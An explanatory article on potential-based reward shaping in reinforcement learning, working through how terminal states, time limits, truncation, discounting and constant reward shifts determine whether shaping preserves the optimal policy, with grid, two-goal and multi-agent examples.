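# Terminal states, time limits and finite horizons in potential-based reward shaping

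## What are potential-based shaping, terminal states and time limits?

Potential-based reward shaping is a technique in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. A designer adds extra rewards that guide the program towards a distant goal without changing which behaviour is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that one form of extra reward has this property. In its simple form, their result concerns tasks that never end. Most training consists of short attempts that end when the task is over or a time limit is reached, and whether the guarantee still holds depends on how the designer handles those endings.

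### A grid with one reward

A small navigation task illustrates most of the terms. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) trained learning programs, or agents, on a 9-by-9 grid, including the outer wall. The agent starts in one corner and has to reach a goal in the opposite corner, passing through the single gap in a line of lava. Stepping into the lava ends the attempt with no reward, and any attempt that reaches 324 steps also ends. In the experiment, the agent has to turn before it can change direction, sees only the few cells around it and earns somewhat less for arriving late. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose instead that the agent knows which cell it is in, moves one cell at a time in any of the four directions, and earns exactly 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for everything else.

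The agent's cell is the *state*, s, and a move is an *action*, a. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state, such as "go right until the wall, then down". An *episode* is one attempt, from the starting cell to wherever the agent stops. Such a task is a Markov decision process (MDP) when the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

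An agent that cares about speed needs some way to prefer an early reward to a late one. The usual device is the *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1 by which a reward loses weight for each step of delay. The *return* is the discounted sum of everything the agent earns:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The shortest route across the grid takes 12 moves. An agent that takes it collects its reward of 1 on the twelfth move, so with the experiment's γ = 0.99 its return is 0.99^11, or about 0.895. A detour of two moves lowers the return to 0.878. The *value function* V(s) of a policy is the expected return from state s onwards if the agent follows that policy. An *optimal policy* has the highest value attainable in every state, and V* denotes its value function. On the grid, V* is 1 next to the goal, 0.99 one cell further back and 0.895 at the start.

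An untrained agent has learned none of this. In nearly all of its early episodes, it wanders until it falls into the lava or runs out of time. Both outcomes earn 0, so these episodes look equally bad. Researchers call such a reward *sparse*. The obvious remedy is to reward progress, for example by giving the agent 1/12 for every move that brings it closer to the goal.

This remedy fails, and on the grid it fails badly. An agent that walks straight to the goal would now collect a discounted total of about 1.84, of which 0.95 is bonus. But an agent that keeps stepping forward and back collects 1/12 on every second move, and its discounted total approaches 4.19, so the best policy is to keep moving back and forth. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tried a bonus of this type in 20 training runs, and none of the agents learned the task.

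In the best-known case, reported in 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, says this failure prompted the 1999 theorem.

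### The potential and the 1999 theorem

The repair is to charge for moving away as well as paying for moving closer, and to do it with the right discounting. The designer first assigns every state a number Φ(s), the *potential*, as a guess at how promising that state is. The *shaping reward* for moving from s to s′ is then

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

and the agent trains on the task reward plus F. The designer still judges it by the task reward alone.

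On the grid, a natural potential is minus the number of moves left to the goal, divided by 12, which runs from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal. Khabibullaev and Dandekar used this scaling for one of their potentials. The first move forward then earns a shaping reward of 0.99 × (−11/12) + 1, or about 0.093, and stepping back earns about −0.073. After discounting, the round trip earns roughly 0.02. So it is not quite right to say that a loop earns nothing under potential-based shaping, and Bahrpeyma warns against this wording. But looping cannot raise the agent's total relative to other behaviour. An agent that moves back and forth forever collects shaping rewards with a discounted total of exactly 1. An agent that walks to the goal and stays there also collects exactly 1 from shaping, plus the task reward. Shaping therefore gives the agent no reason to prefer one behaviour over the other.

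The theorem generalises this to any MDP. Adding a shaping reward of the form F leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, a property called *policy invariance*. This holds for any potential the designer chooses, even a poor one, and the designer does not need to know how the environment works. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Without further assumptions about the task, any other kind of added reward can make a suboptimal policy look best in at least one environment, though it may be harmless in others.

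The proof is short enough to give. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the paper, sets it out with action values. Let Q*(s, a) be the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally from then on. These values satisfy the Bellman equation, which splits a return into the next reward and everything after it:

Q*(s, a) = E[ r + γ max Q*(s′, a′) ],

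where E is the average over possible next states and the maximum runs over the next action a′. Now subtract Φ(s) from both sides. Inside the brackets, add γΦ(s′) and take it away again, moving the subtracted copy into the maximum. The result is

Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ r + F + γ max ( Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′) ) ].

This is the Bellman equation of the shaped task with Q* − Φ as the action values, so the shaped task's optimal action values are the original ones minus Φ(s). Because Φ(s) is the same for every action in a given state, subtracting it does not change which action has the highest value.

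The same relation holds for the value function, and for any policy, good or bad. With a prime marking the shaped task,

V′(s) = V(s) − Φ(s).

Shaping raises the optimal value at the start of the grid from 0.895 to 1.895, because the potential there is −1. Near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal, because shaping does not change the difference in value between two policies.

The identity also shows why V* would be a good potential. If Φ equalled V*, the optimal value in the shaped task would be 0 everywhere, and the agent would have no long-range consequences left to learn. Designers don't know V* in advance, so they approximate it. For a grid on which every step gave a reward of −1 and a move went in the intended direction with probability 0.8 (and in a random direction otherwise), Ng and colleagues used minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, reasoning that an attempted step makes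 about 0.8 steps of progress. Eric Wiewiora showed in 2003 that, for an agent that keeps its estimates in a table, adding the shaping reward is equivalent to starting the unshaped learner with Φ as its initial estimates. Bahrpeyma points out that the two learners behave identically only if they choose actions by comparing values within a state and ignore the absolute level.

None of this predicts how fast the agent learns. On the lava grid, Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested two potentials that both satisfy the theorem. The one based on the shortest walkable path sped up learning, while the one based on straight-line distance, which ignores the lava, did no better than no shaping.

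What the theorem does require is a suitable setting. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, spell out the simple case:

- the episode goes on for ever;
- γ is strictly below 1;
- the potential is bounded, meaning that it stays between some fixed lowest and highest number.

Under these conditions, discounting shrinks the potential of a state reached many steps later towards zero, so it contributes almost nothing to the return from the start. Without the bound, the potential could grow faster than discounting shrinks it.

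A standard way to treat a task with a goal as endless is to add an *absorbing state*, which the agent enters once the task is done, can never leave, and earns no further reward in. This also covers the undiscounted case, γ = 1. In that case, Klassen's version of the theorem assumes that every policy eventually reaches the absorbing state, and the value identity requires that state to have a potential of zero.

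### Three ways for an episode to stop

An agent can stop for three reasons, two of which occur on the lava grid. The three reasons differ in what would have happened next if the agent had continued.

*Termination* is an ending defined by the task, after which no further reward is possible. For example, the agent reaches the goal or steps into lava, or a walking robot falls when its task is to stay upright. The state in which this happens is a *terminal state*, and its value is 0 by definition, since the agent takes no more actions there.

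A *deadline* is a time limit that is part of the task, so nothing after it counts. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) give an example in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*. The agent starts in a safe state where waiting earns nothing. It can jump once for a reward of 1, but it lands in a trap where it receives −1 on every later step. The game lasts a fixed number of steps, and the best policy is to wait until the last one and then jump. An agent that cannot tell how much time remains cannot follow this policy, and in any game longer than one step, its best policy is never to jump. The time remaining is therefore part of the state when there is a deadline, even if the designer's state description omits it.

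*Truncation* occurs when the training set-up stops a task that would otherwise continue, as the 324-step limit does on the lava grid. An agent that reaches this limit is on an ordinary cell and could have walked to the goal from there with more time. Designers impose such limits to stop an agent from circling forever and to expose it to more varied situations through frequent restarts. Truncation can also happen when a robot goes out of bounds, an example given in *Handling Time Limits*, a guide to the Farama Foundation's Gymnasium, which is a programming interface for reinforcement-learning environments.

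Gymnasium uses two terms where the distinction above has three. Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* treats a deadline as termination because the limit is part of the task, and calls for including the remaining time in the agent's observations. This is reasonable for software, but for shaping it helps to keep deadlines separate, because a deadline can end an episode in any state, whereas goals and lava pits are particular states that the designer knows beforehand. The literature also classifies tasks by *horizon*. A finite-horizon task lasts a fixed number of steps, an indefinite-horizon task must end but at no set time, and a continuing task never ends.

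The kind of ending matters to the learning algorithm because of *bootstrapping*. Most algorithms do not wait for an episode to finish before they learn from it. After each step they nudge their estimate of V(s) towards the target

r + γV(s′),

the reward just received plus the discounted value that the agent currently assigns to the next state, which stands in for all the rewards it has not yet seen. At a termination there are no such rewards, so the target is r alone. The same goes for a deadline. At a truncation the missing rewards are real, and the target keeps its second part. If the clock cuts an episode when the agent is two moves from the goal, and its estimates are accurate, the right target for that last step is 0.99 × 0.99, about 0.98. Treating the cut as a termination makes it 0, and tells the agent that a cell two moves from success is worthless.

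Pardo and colleagues show how much the handling of a time limit can change what an agent learns. They trained three agents on a small grid with a reward of 50 in one corner and 20 in the opposite one, a penalty of 1 per move and no penalty for standing still. Every episode stopped after three steps. The first agent received the remaining time as an input and treated the limit as a deadline. It learned to go to the nearest goal if it could get there in time, and otherwise to stay put. The second did not receive the time and bootstrapped at the limit, as is right for a truncation. It learned to head for the goal worth 50 from any distance, which is the best plan for an agent with unlimited time. The third did not receive the time either, but treated the limit as a termination. It always headed for the nearest goal, even when it had no chance of arriving, which is wrong whether the limit is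 a deadline or a truncation. The experiment used no shaping reward, so these differences came entirely from how the time limit was handled.

With shaping, an implementation must also handle the potential of the state in which an episode stops. The simple form of the theorem avoids this issue because its episodes either run forever or end in a suitable absorbing state. In practice, as *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) describes, an implementation stops at a terminal state or a terminal time, and the designer's potential is often non-zero in every state. If an episode stops in state s_N after N steps, the sum of the shaping rewards then keeps a final term, γ^N Φ(s_N), which discounting would have reduced to zero in an endless task.

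## What is left of the shaping reward when an episode ends, and can it change the best policy?

When an episode stops, its shaping rewards add up to the end-state term, γ^N Φ(s_N), minus the potential of the starting state. The agent influences where the episode stops but not where it starts, so the end-state term can make a worse policy look better.

### The sum, line by line

Take an episode of three moves through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃. After discounting, its three shaping rewards are

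γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀),

γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁),

γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂).

The potentials of s₁ and s₂ each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel when we add the three lines. This telescoping sum leaves γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

Grześ derives the general case in the same way. Let G be the ordinary return of an episode of N moves and G′ its return with shaping. Written out in full,

G′ = [r₁ + γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[r₂ + γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γ^(N−1) [r_N + γΦ(s_N) − Φ(s_(N−1))].

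Collecting the task rewards, then the potentials with a plus sign, then those with a minus sign gives

G′ = G + [γΦ(s₁) + γ²Φ(s₂) + … + γ^N Φ(s_N)] − [Φ(s₀) + γΦ(s₁) + … + γ^(N−1) Φ(s_(N−1))].

Both brackets contain every term from γΦ(s₁) to γ^(N−1) Φ(s_(N−1)). These cancel, and the result is

G′ = G + γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

This holds for every episode, whatever policy produced it. It does not depend on how the environment works, how good a guess the potential is, or how much the agent can see. Khabibullaev and Dandekar use the last point because the 1999 theorem concerns policies with access to the full state, while their agent sees only a few cells of the lava grid. Since the sum holds for every path, the guarantee carries over to such an agent, except for the shaping reward left over when the time limit cuts an episode short.

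At a time limit they compute the potential as usual. In the lava grid, for example, suppose the potential runs from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal, and two agents both use up their 324 steps without reaching the goal. Neither earns any reward from the task. If one agent ends on its starting cell, its shaping rewards add up to 1 − 0.99^324, or about 0.961. If the other ends right next to the goal, its shaping rewards add up to about 0.997. This small difference comes entirely from where the two agents happened to be when the episode was cut off.

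Averaging over the episodes that a policy produces gives its expected shaped return:

E[G′] = E[G] + E[γ^N Φ(s_N)] − E[Φ(s₀)].

The start term, E[Φ(s₀)], does not change the ranking of policies. The starting state is either fixed or drawn at random by the environment before the agent acts, so shaping subtracts the same E[Φ(s₀)] from every policy's score.

The end-state term, E[γ^N Φ(s_N)], can differ between policies. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes it as implicitly dependent on the agent's actions, since the agent can affect its final state. In many tasks the agent can also affect N by finishing sooner or later. In effect, the agent trains on a slightly different task, in which the last action earns an extra reward of γΦ(s_N).

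*On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) concludes from the same formula that maximising the shaped return is not the same as maximising the original one. The two objectives do differ, but they can still have the same best policy. Shaping reverses the order of two policies only if the worse one gains more from the end-state term than it loses in ordinary return, compared with the better one.

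None of this contradicts the Bellman-equation proof of the 1999 theorem. In that proof, the shaped value of a state is its original value minus its potential. An end state has an original value of 0, so its shaped value should be −Φ(s_N). But Grześ points out that planning methods and learning algorithms set it to 0. This makes the value of the final move higher than in the proof by γΦ(s_N), or lower if the potential is negative.

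The literature disagrees about how much of this the 1999 paper already covered. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, credit it with a guarantee for both infinite and finite horizons. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* describes the original proof as covering only endless tasks and tasks with a set absorbing state, and Bahrpeyma attributes the condition on end states to Grześ. According to Grześ, Ng and colleagues dealt with the shaping reward for moves *out of* a goal state, but the important quantity is the goal's own potential, which enters the shaping reward on the move *into* the goal. The problem is easy to miss in an undiscounted task with a single absorbing state, because every policy that finishes the task ends with the same potential.

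### Two end states with different potentials

The simplest example in which the best policy changes first appeared in Grześ's 2010 doctoral thesis. An agent in a state with a potential of 0 has two possible moves, each of which ends the episode. One leads to g₁, which has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1000. The other leads to g₂, which has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10.

Without shaping, g₂ is plainly better. With shaping, the move to g₁ earns 1000γ and the move to g₂ earns 100 + 10γ. The worthless end state is therefore the better choice whenever

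1000γ > 100 + 10γ,

which means γ > 10/99, or about 0.101. With a typical discount factor of 0.99, g₁ wins by 990 to 109.9. With γ = 0.1, g₂ still wins by 101 to 100, although the two potentials are as unequal as before.

More generally, the choice reverses when γ times the difference in potential exceeds the difference in reward. Grześ notes that some potentials will do this for any fixed nonzero γ. At γ = 0.99, a difference in potential of slightly more than 101 is enough, so a potential of 120 on g₁ would have the same effect as 1000.

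A designer might choose potentials like these by wrongly assuming that the reward was at g₁ and scoring states by their closeness to it. In an endless task, the theorem would guarantee that g₂ remained the best choice even with these potentials.

To see why, suppose that γ = 0.99 and the episode does not stop at g₁. Instead the agent stays there for ever and goes on receiving shaping rewards. The move into g₁ earns 990, as before. Each later step starts and finishes in g₁, so it earns 0.99 × 1000 − 1000 = −10. The discounted sum of all these later losses is

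−10 × (0.99 + 0.99² + 0.99³ + …) = −990.

So later negative shaping rewards cancel everything the agent received for entering g₁, and its shaping rewards add up to 0. The same happens at g₂, with smaller numbers. The two then differ only by the task reward of 100, so g₂ is better. If the episode stops on arrival, the agent keeps the 990 because it never receives the negative rewards.

This can happen even in a task without two labelled goals. Grześ points out that an episode with a fixed number of steps can end in many different states, and each counts as an end state in the formula. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) makes the same point about the time limits common in training, which may cut episodes off in states with any potential.

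### The same result from a planner's point of view

Grześ gives a second proof, for stochastic shortest path problems, which are undiscounted tasks where the agent starts in s₀ and eventually reaches one of several goals. This proof does not follow individual episodes. A planner with an accurate model of the environment can solve these problems by linear programming, which maximises a weighted sum of unknowns subject to linear constraints.

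The unknowns here are written λ(s, a), the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s during an episode. Every policy has its own set of these counts. The expected return is each possible move's reward times the expected number of times the agent makes that move, added up over all moves. The constraints make sure that the counts are consistent:

- the agent leaves every ordinary state as often as it enters it;
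- it leaves the starting state once more than it enters it;
- it enters exactly one goal and never leaves it.

Now add the shaping rewards. With γ = 1, every move into a state adds that state's potential, and every move out of it subtracts the same potential. For an ordinary state, arrivals and departures balance, so its potential cancels. The starting state has one extra departure, which leaves −Φ(s₀). A goal has arrivals but no departures, so nothing cancels its potential. The expected total of the shaping rewards is

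Σ Φ(g) × P(the episode ends in g) − Φ(s₀),

where the sum runs over the goals g. (Grześ's printed formula omits the start term, but this makes no difference, because the term is the same for every policy.)

The probabilities add up to 1, and the policy determines how they are divided among the goals. Unequal potentials therefore reward the agent for ending in one goal rather than another. The sum is fixed only if all the goals have the same potential. In the two-goal example with γ = 1, let p be the probability that the agent ends in g₁. Its expected task reward is 100(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0. With shaping, this becomes 110 + 890p, which is highest at p = 1.

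The formula also applies when the agent can influence how likely each terminal state is but can't choose one outright. Suppose a robot earns 10 for reaching its charging dock and nothing for ending up in a ditch. A careful route leads to the dock with probability 0.9 and a fast one with probability 0.5, so their expected returns are 9 and 5. If the dock has a potential of 0 and the ditch has a potential of 30, shaping adds an expected 3 to the careful route and 15 to the fast one. The fast route then has the higher expected return, 20 compared with 12, because it ends in the ditch more often.

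Grześ does the same calculation for endless discounted tasks, where λ(s, a) is a discounted count. All the λ terms cancel, leaving only the negative of the starting state's average potential. The planner cannot influence this number, so shaping cannot affect its choice of policy.

In this second proof, the planner has a complete model of the environment and solves the shaped task exactly, yet it still chooses the wrong goal. The error is therefore in the shaped task itself, and longer training or better exploration would not correct it.

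### Two agents and a new equilibrium

When several agents share an environment, the best policy for each depends on what the others do. Researchers therefore look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of policies, one for each agent, in which no agent can raise its expected return by changing only its own policy. Devlin and Kudenko proved that potential-based shaping leaves the set of Nash equilibria unchanged. Their proof treats play as an infinite sequence of states, so the shaping rewards add up to −Φ(s₀), with no end-state term.

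Grześ showed that the result can fail when play stops after a finite number of steps. His counterexample is a coordination game that goes back to Boutilier (1999), in *Sequential Optimality and Coordination in Multiagent Systems*, with the payoffs that Devlin and Kudenko used. Two agents each choose action a or b at every step, and both want the highest payoff. In the starting state x₁, only agent 1's choice matters:

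- If agent 1 chooses b, the agents go to x₃ and from there to x₆, where they earn 9 whatever they do.
- If agent 1 chooses a, they go to x₂, where they have to coordinate. If they choose the same action they reach x₄ and earn 10. If they choose different actions they reach x₅ and lose 10.

Devlin and Kudenko count three equilibria in this game. In two of them, the agents go to x₂ and coordinate on either a or b. In the third, agent 1 takes the safe reward of 9. Strictly speaking, this third equilibrium requires agent 2 to be unpredictable in x₂, since otherwise agent 1 could go there and match its choice. Ending in x₅ is not an equilibrium, because either agent could do better by switching its action.

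Now suppose the game stops after two steps, x₅ has potential M, and every other state has potential 0. Without discounting, the agents receive −10 + M for ending in x₅, and the payoffs for the other two outcomes do not change.

| Outcome | Task payoff | Shaped payoff, M = 15 | Shaped payoff, M = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₄: same action | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| x₅: different actions | −10 | 5 | 20 |
| x₆: safe choice | 9 | 9 | 9 |

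Grześ says only that a sufficiently large M creates a new equilibrium at x₅. Without discounting, the threshold is M = 20. If agent 1 plans to choose a in x₂ and agent 2 plans to choose b, their return is −10 + M. Either agent could switch and earn 10, and agent 1 could also choose b at the start and earn 9, so neither gains from changing its plan if −10 + M is at least 10. At M = 19, agent 1 no longer gains from the safe choice at the start, but either agent still gains from switching to coordinate with the other. With discounting, −10γ + γ²M must be at least 10γ, which raises the threshold to 20/γ, or about 20.2 at γ = 0.99.

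Above the threshold, the original equilibria also disappear. If both agents plan to choose a in x₂, each can gain by switching to b, because x₅ now yields more than x₄. The safe choice is no longer stable either, because both outcomes reachable from x₂ now yield more than 9. Shaping has therefore added a bad equilibrium and left the agents with no stable way to coordinate on the outcome that yields the most in the real task.

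Devlin and Kudenko's experiments with this game may seem to contradict this. They trained pairs of agents with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns action values, at γ = 1. In one condition, they tried to encourage miscoordination by giving potentials of 5, 10 and 15 to x₁, x₂ and x₅. In 100 repetitions of 100,000 episodes each, the agents never settled on x₅. In another condition, they gave bonuses of 5, 10 and 30 for entering the same states. These bonuses were not potential-based, and the agents did settle on x₅.

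But the experiment could not have revealed the end-state problem, for two reasons. A potential of 15 on x₅ is below the threshold of 20. The agents also made 300,000 choices in 100,000 episodes, or three per episode, although reaching any outcome takes only two. The third choice was presumably a move back to x₁. If so, every episode ended in the same state after the same number of steps, and the end-state term was identical for all policies. If episodes had stopped at the outcome, a potential of 30 on x₅ would have put it 10 points ahead of x₄, the same lead that the plain bonus gave it.

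The misleading potential changed what the agents learned. They coordinated successfully 72% of the time without shaping and 0% of the time with the misleading potential. With it, they took the safe 9 instead, which is an equilibrium of the original game. Shaping can therefore steer learners from one existing equilibrium to another, even when the end-state term is harmless, because it changes what they explore.

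### When the end-state term is harmless

In Bahrpeyma's formulation, the potential that remains at the end of an episode must not depend on the agent's actions. Setting the potential to zero at every end state is one way to meet this condition, but some tasks meet it without any correction.

The clearest case is a task with only one reachable end state and a fixed number of steps. Jenner and colleagues prove that the shaping rewards of any two finite paths have the same discounted sum if the paths have the same start, end and length. For example, a delivery van that starts at its depot and must return after exactly ten moves can take any route, but its discounted shaping rewards always add up to γ¹⁰Φ(depot) − Φ(depot). The number of moves, N, has to be fixed because γ^N would otherwise vary between routes. Without discounting, it is enough that the van always finishes at the depot.

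The end state can also be random, as long as the agent cannot influence it. A program that forecasts the weather for 30 days may earn a reward for each accurate forecast, but its forecasts do not change the weather. If the state consists only of the day's weather, the end-state term has the same expected value under every policy.

In other tasks the potential is zero at the end by definition. *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a trading game with a known mathematical solution, in which a learning agent plays the broker. The potential at each step was the optimal value of the current state, which is zero at the final step because no payoffs remain. The game always began in the same state, so shaping changed every episode's return by the same constant and did not change the ranking of policies. Shaping also had no clear benefit across five pairs of training runs, where it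 raised the mean payoff by 1.57 with a 95% interval from −5.00 to 8.14.

Finally, the term may depend on the agent's actions but be too small to matter. For the 324-step limit on the lava grid, Khabibullaev and Dandekar calculate that shaping can change the difference in return between two policies by at most 2 × 0.99^324 times the largest absolute value of the potential. If the potential stays between −1 and 1, this maximum is about 0.08. Two policies whose returns differ by more than that keep their order. Policies that always reach the goal or the lava in time are unaffected, because the experiment gives those end states a potential of zero.

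## How do discounting and episode length set the size and direction of the distortion?

The end-state term, γ^N Φ(s_N), depends on where the agent stops and how many steps it takes to get there. The two-goal example showed the effect of the stopping state. To isolate the effect of the number of steps, suppose every end state has the same potential, C.

### The same potential at every ending

Without discounting, shaping doesn't change the ranking of policies if every policy eventually ends the episode and all episodes end at the same potential, as in the delivery van example. If a policy never ends the episode, the running total of its shaping rewards rises and falls with the potential of the agent's current state, and may never converge to a value we can compare with the other policies' totals.

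When γ is below 1, the end-state term γ^N C approaches zero as N grows. The agent therefore gets a larger bonus by stopping early if C is positive, and a smaller penalty by stopping late if C is negative.

For example, suppose γ = 0.9 and the agent can either earn 1 on step 2 and stop, or earn 1.5 on step 5 and stop. At the start, the early reward is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.900 and the late one is worth 0.9⁴ × 1.5 = 0.984, so waiting is better. Shaping adds 0.81C to the early plan and 0.590C to the late one. It also subtracts Φ(s₀) from both, which the table leaves out.

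| Plan | C = 0 | C = 0.3 | C = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earn 1 on step 2 | 0.900 | 1.143 | 1.305 |
| Earn 1.5 on step 5 | 0.984 | 1.161 | 1.279 |

The order reverses when 0.2195C exceeds 0.0842, so when C is above about 0.383. A negative C can make the agent wait when the early plan is better. If the late reward were only 1.3, for example, it would be worth 0.853, less than the early plan, but the agent would still wait for it at any C below about −0.214.

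A discount factor closer to 1 makes the choice harder to reverse. At γ = 0.99, the two plans' end-state terms differ by only 0.029C and the lead of the late reward of 1.5 grows to 0.451, so reversing the choice takes a C of about 15.5. But unequal potentials become more dangerous as γ rises. In the two-goal example, shaping made the worthless goal preferable only at discount factors above 0.101. No discount factor is safe in general, because raising γ weakens the incentive to stop at a particular time but strengthens the incentive to stop in a particular place.

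In one common type of task, a constant end potential usually does no harm. Suppose the only reward is r for reaching a goal, and nothing else ends the episode. An agent that arrives on step N collects

γ^(N−1) r + γ^N C = γ^(N−1) (r + γC).

This is what it would collect in an unshaped task with a goal worth r + γC. As long as r + γC is positive, shaping multiplies every policy's return by the same factor, and the fastest route is still the best. This holds even if the arrival time is partly random.

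If r + γC is negative, an agent that can wander forever at zero reward will never go to the goal. Wandering gives it a shaped return of −Φ(s₀), as in any endless task, and reaching the goal at any time gives it less. This happens when C is below −r/γ, which is about −1.01 for a reward of 1 at γ = 0.99.

Positive constants are risky too when episodes can end in more than one way. In the simplified lava grid, the goal is 12 moves away and worth 1. If the lava is one move from the start and both endings have potential C, stepping straight into the lava yields 0.99C and walking to the goal yields 0.895 + 0.886C. The lava is the better choice for any C above about 8.6, because the agent gets the end-state term 11 steps sooner by dying.

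### Adding a constant to every reward

Designers often create a constant end potential without meaning to. Many tasks subtract a small amount on every step to encourage speed, and some training methods add a constant to all rewards for other reasons. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that such a shift is a shaping reward in disguise. If every state has the potential

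k = c/(γ − 1),

then the shaping reward on each step is γk − k = c. Since γ − 1 is negative, k has the opposite sign to c. A penalty of 0.5 per step at γ = 0.99 corresponds to a potential of +50 everywhere.

It is tempting to conclude from the 1999 theorem that a constant shift can never change the best policy. In an endless task that is correct, because every policy receives the same extra amount, c/(1 − γ). In an episode of N steps, however, the shifts add up to

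c + γc + … + γ^(N−1) c = γ^N k − k.

The first term on the right is an end-state term with C = k. With the penalty of 0.5, the agent is in the same position as if every end state had a potential of 50, and it gains by stopping early.

The theorem applies only if the last step cancels the potential. If the end state has a potential of zero, the last shaping reward is 0 − k, which is −50 in this example, whereas a plain shift would give −0.5. The discounted shaping rewards then add up to exactly −50 in every episode, regardless of length. A constant shift is therefore equivalent to shaping with a constant potential only if the reward added at the last step is −k.

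Sun, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping*, studied how reward shifts affect learning. An agent that learns action values usually starts with estimates near zero. A negative shift pushes the true values below that, so untried actions look better than tried ones and the agent explores more. A positive shift makes untried actions look worse, which is useful in offline learning, where the agent has only a fixed set of recorded experience and its estimates for anything outside that set are unreliable.

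Sun and colleagues begin by stating that adding b to every reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged, because it raises all the optimal action values by b/(1 − γ), the discounted sum of b over an endless future. Müller and Kudenko object that this statement omits the requirement that terminal states have zero potential, and that the shift can therefore change the optimal policy in a task that ends.

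They are right about the general claim, but the objection hardly weakens the exploration experiments Sun and colleagues ran with negative shifts. One of their tasks was Mountain Car, in which a car has to gather momentum to climb a hill and receives −1 per step until it gets there. A shift of −0.5 changes this to −1.5 per step, which multiplies every return by 1.5 and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. The others were grid navigation tasks in which an episode ends only when the agent reaches the goal or the time limit. In these tasks, a negative shift makes the goal more attractive than wandering, as a positive C does, and still favours the fastest route.

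A negative shift causes trouble when the agent can end the episode early by failing. On the simplified lava grid, again with lava one move from the start, a shift of −0.5 gives an agent that steps into the lava a return of −0.5, while an agent that walks to the goal gets 0.895 − 5.68, or about −4.79. Stepping into the lava at once is therefore the best policy, as it is for any penalty above about 0.086 per step. A positive shift can instead keep the agent from finishing. If the agent can wander forever, a bonus of just over 0.0101 per step makes wandering better than reaching a goal worth 1.

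Sun and colleagues used much larger positive shifts in their offline experiments, typically +8 per step and up to +50, on simulated robots that learn to hop or walk. In these tasks a fall ends the episode, so the shift also raises the value of staying upright compared with moving fast. A shift of +8 improved learning in most of their tests, but larger constants hindered it on one of the hopping datasets. They attribute the gains to more cautious value estimates. They may well be right, but some of the effect could come from the changed objective, and comparing different constants cannot separate the two.

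Researchers have since applied reward shifting to tasks where episodes vary a lot in length. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2025) trained agents to control a genetic algorithm, which searches for better solutions by mutating and recombining candidates. At each iteration, the agent chooses how many candidates to create. An episode ends when the search succeeds or reaches a step limit. They shifted the reward to improve exploration, and found that one of their two learning algorithms did best with γ = 1.

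At γ = 1, no constant potential can reproduce a shift, because solving for k would require dividing by zero. The shift adds cN to the return, and whether that matters depends on how closely the number of steps tracks the real objective. Suppose the reward is minus the number of candidates evaluated. A search with 10 iterations of 20 evaluations returns −200, and one with 25 iterations of 6 evaluations returns −150, so the second is better. A shift of −5 per iteration changes the returns to −250 and −275, which makes the first look better. Nguyen and colleagues report that their trained policies perform about as well as one derived from theory, so there is no sign that the shift did harm in their case. This result supports the method on that problem but does not guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

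Sometimes nobody chooses the constant. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines systems that infer a scoring function from people's comparisons of behaviour and then use it as a reward. Adding a constant to this function does not change how well it fits the comparisons, so the data cannot determine the constant. In tasks of varying length, its value can determine whether the agent gains by ending the episode. The paper's remedy is to add endless zero-reward steps after each ending and include them in the learning. This gives the function a fixed reference point, and in the experiments its highest value moved closer to zero. An agent that picks the highest-scoring action in each state does not have the problem, because adding a constant does not change which action scores highest.

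Müller and Kudenko add b/(γ − 1) to the potential of every non-terminal state, choosing b to cancel any constant reward and match the agent's initial estimates. In one of their grid tasks, each step has a reward of −1 and γ is 0.95. With initial estimates of zero, b is 1, which cancels the penalty on every step except the last. The last step's reward rises by 20, and the shift's discounted total is 20 in every episode, so the best policy doesn't change. But Müller and Kudenko warn that such a large final reward can draw an untrained agent towards any ending, good or bad. A shift of the opposite sign can drive the agent away from all endings, including the goal.

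### Episodes of a fixed length

If every episode lasts exactly T steps, the agent cannot gain by stopping early or late. A constant end potential C adds the same γ^T C to every return, so it does not change the ranking of policies, and neither does a constant reward shift. Only differences in potential between the possible final states can change that ranking.

Discounting limits how much these differences matter. The bound that Khabibullaev and Dandekar calculated for the lava grid holds for any T: shaping can move the difference between two policies' returns by at most

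2γ^T max|Φ|.

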